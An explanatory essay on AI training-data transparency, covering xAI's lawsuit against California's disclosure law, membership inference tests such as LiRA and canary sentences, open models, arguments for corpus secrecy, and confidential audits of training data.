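xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in December 2025. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)), and that disclosure would give competitors a roadmap. It also claims that the law violates its right to free speech.

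In March 2026, a federal court accepted that xAI had the right to sue over California's AI training data law but refused to suspend it. The court found the trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. This is understandable, because it's hard to show that a high-level summary would reveal a secret if you don't say what the secret is. xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP expected a decision later in the year. According to Lawfare, the result could affect other AI transparency laws, because it may determine how strictly courts review them under the First Amendment.

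### Testing whether a model trained on a text

Someone who can't see the corpus can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method measures the model's loss on the text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is low. But loss is also low on simple or formulaic text that the model wasn't trained on.

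A stronger method, LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), compares the loss with what one would expect in either case. The investigator trains many reference models on similar data, some with the text and some without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's losses. If the model under investigation has loss s on the text, the evidence is

Λ = p(s | text included) / p(s | text left out)

Suppose a model's loss on a text averages 2.40 if the text was in the training data and 2.50 if it was not, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both cases. A loss of 2.40 is only 1.65 times as likely if the text was included as if it was not. A publisher who wanted to limit false accusations to 1 percent of the texts that were not included would have to set the threshold at about 2.27, and would detect only 9 percent of the texts that were included. If the training data had contained the text many times and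 the average loss had fallen to 2.00, the same threshold would detect more than 99 percent.

Most pretraining documents resemble the first case. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that each example appears only a few times in training, among a huge number of others, and that investigators struggle to find similar data for their reference models. Membership is also hard to define, since a corpus might lack a newspaper article but contain twenty pages that quote most of it.

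According to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), weaker methods of testing whether a text was in a model's training data often do no better than guessing. LiRA, a stronger attack, beat guessing on pretrained language models, but it takes far more computation because it requires training reference models. A novelist or a small newspaper couldn't afford this for a commercial model.

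Publishers who plan ahead can test whether a model was trained on their website's text. They can generate random sentences, hide half of them on the site, and keep the other half private. If a model later predicts the published sentences clearly better than the private ones, it has almost certainly trained on text from the site or a copy of it. Because all the sentences come from the same generator, publishers don't need reference models. But the test requires access to token probabilities, and the developer's filters may remove the sentences before training.

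Even a perfect membership test would show only whether a text was in the corpus, not whether the corpus was accurate, varied or free of spam.

### Open models and the case for secrecy

Anyone can search the training corpus of a fully open model instead of guessing what it contains, and tools such as OLMoTrace do this for individual outputs. Publishing only the parameters is much less informative. Anyone can download Microsoft's Phi-4, but the AI Accountability Lab gave the document about the model's training data a D and an F. Microsoft may not have meant that document as a formal summary.

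Developers give several reasons for not publishing their corpora, including trade secrecy. That argument is strongest for filters and data mixtures, which take many expensive experiments to find. It is weaker for the names of popular websites, because competitors can crawl those sites anyway.

Copyright gives developers another motive for secrecy, since a list of sources could help rightsholders sue them. The risk of lawsuits is a poor argument against disclosure, because the EU summary exists partly to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

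Privacy is a good reason not to publish a whole corpus, because that would make any personal data in it easier to find, but a developer can still report how much personal data its filters removed. Disclosing filters raises a more serious security concern than disclosing sources, because someone who knew exactly how a quality classifier worked could more easily write propaganda that passes it, much as rewriting documents in Wikipedia's style raised their scores.

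Confidential access would avoid some of these problems. An auditor could work on the developer's premises under a duty of secrecy, or submit search programs to run on the corpus and receive only counts. She could, for example, check how many benchmark questions the corpus contains, or have people read a random sample, without taking any documents away. The AI Office can already do something similar by requesting documentation, but that is the developer's own account of the data.

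An auditor would also need to know that she had the corpus the model was trained on. The developer could commit to a corpus by giving her its hash before training, because any later change to the corpus would change the hash. She could then check that the model trained on it by repeating a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. This takes much less compute than a full run, but small numerical differences between processors can prevent an exact match, and the check covers only the stretches she repeats.
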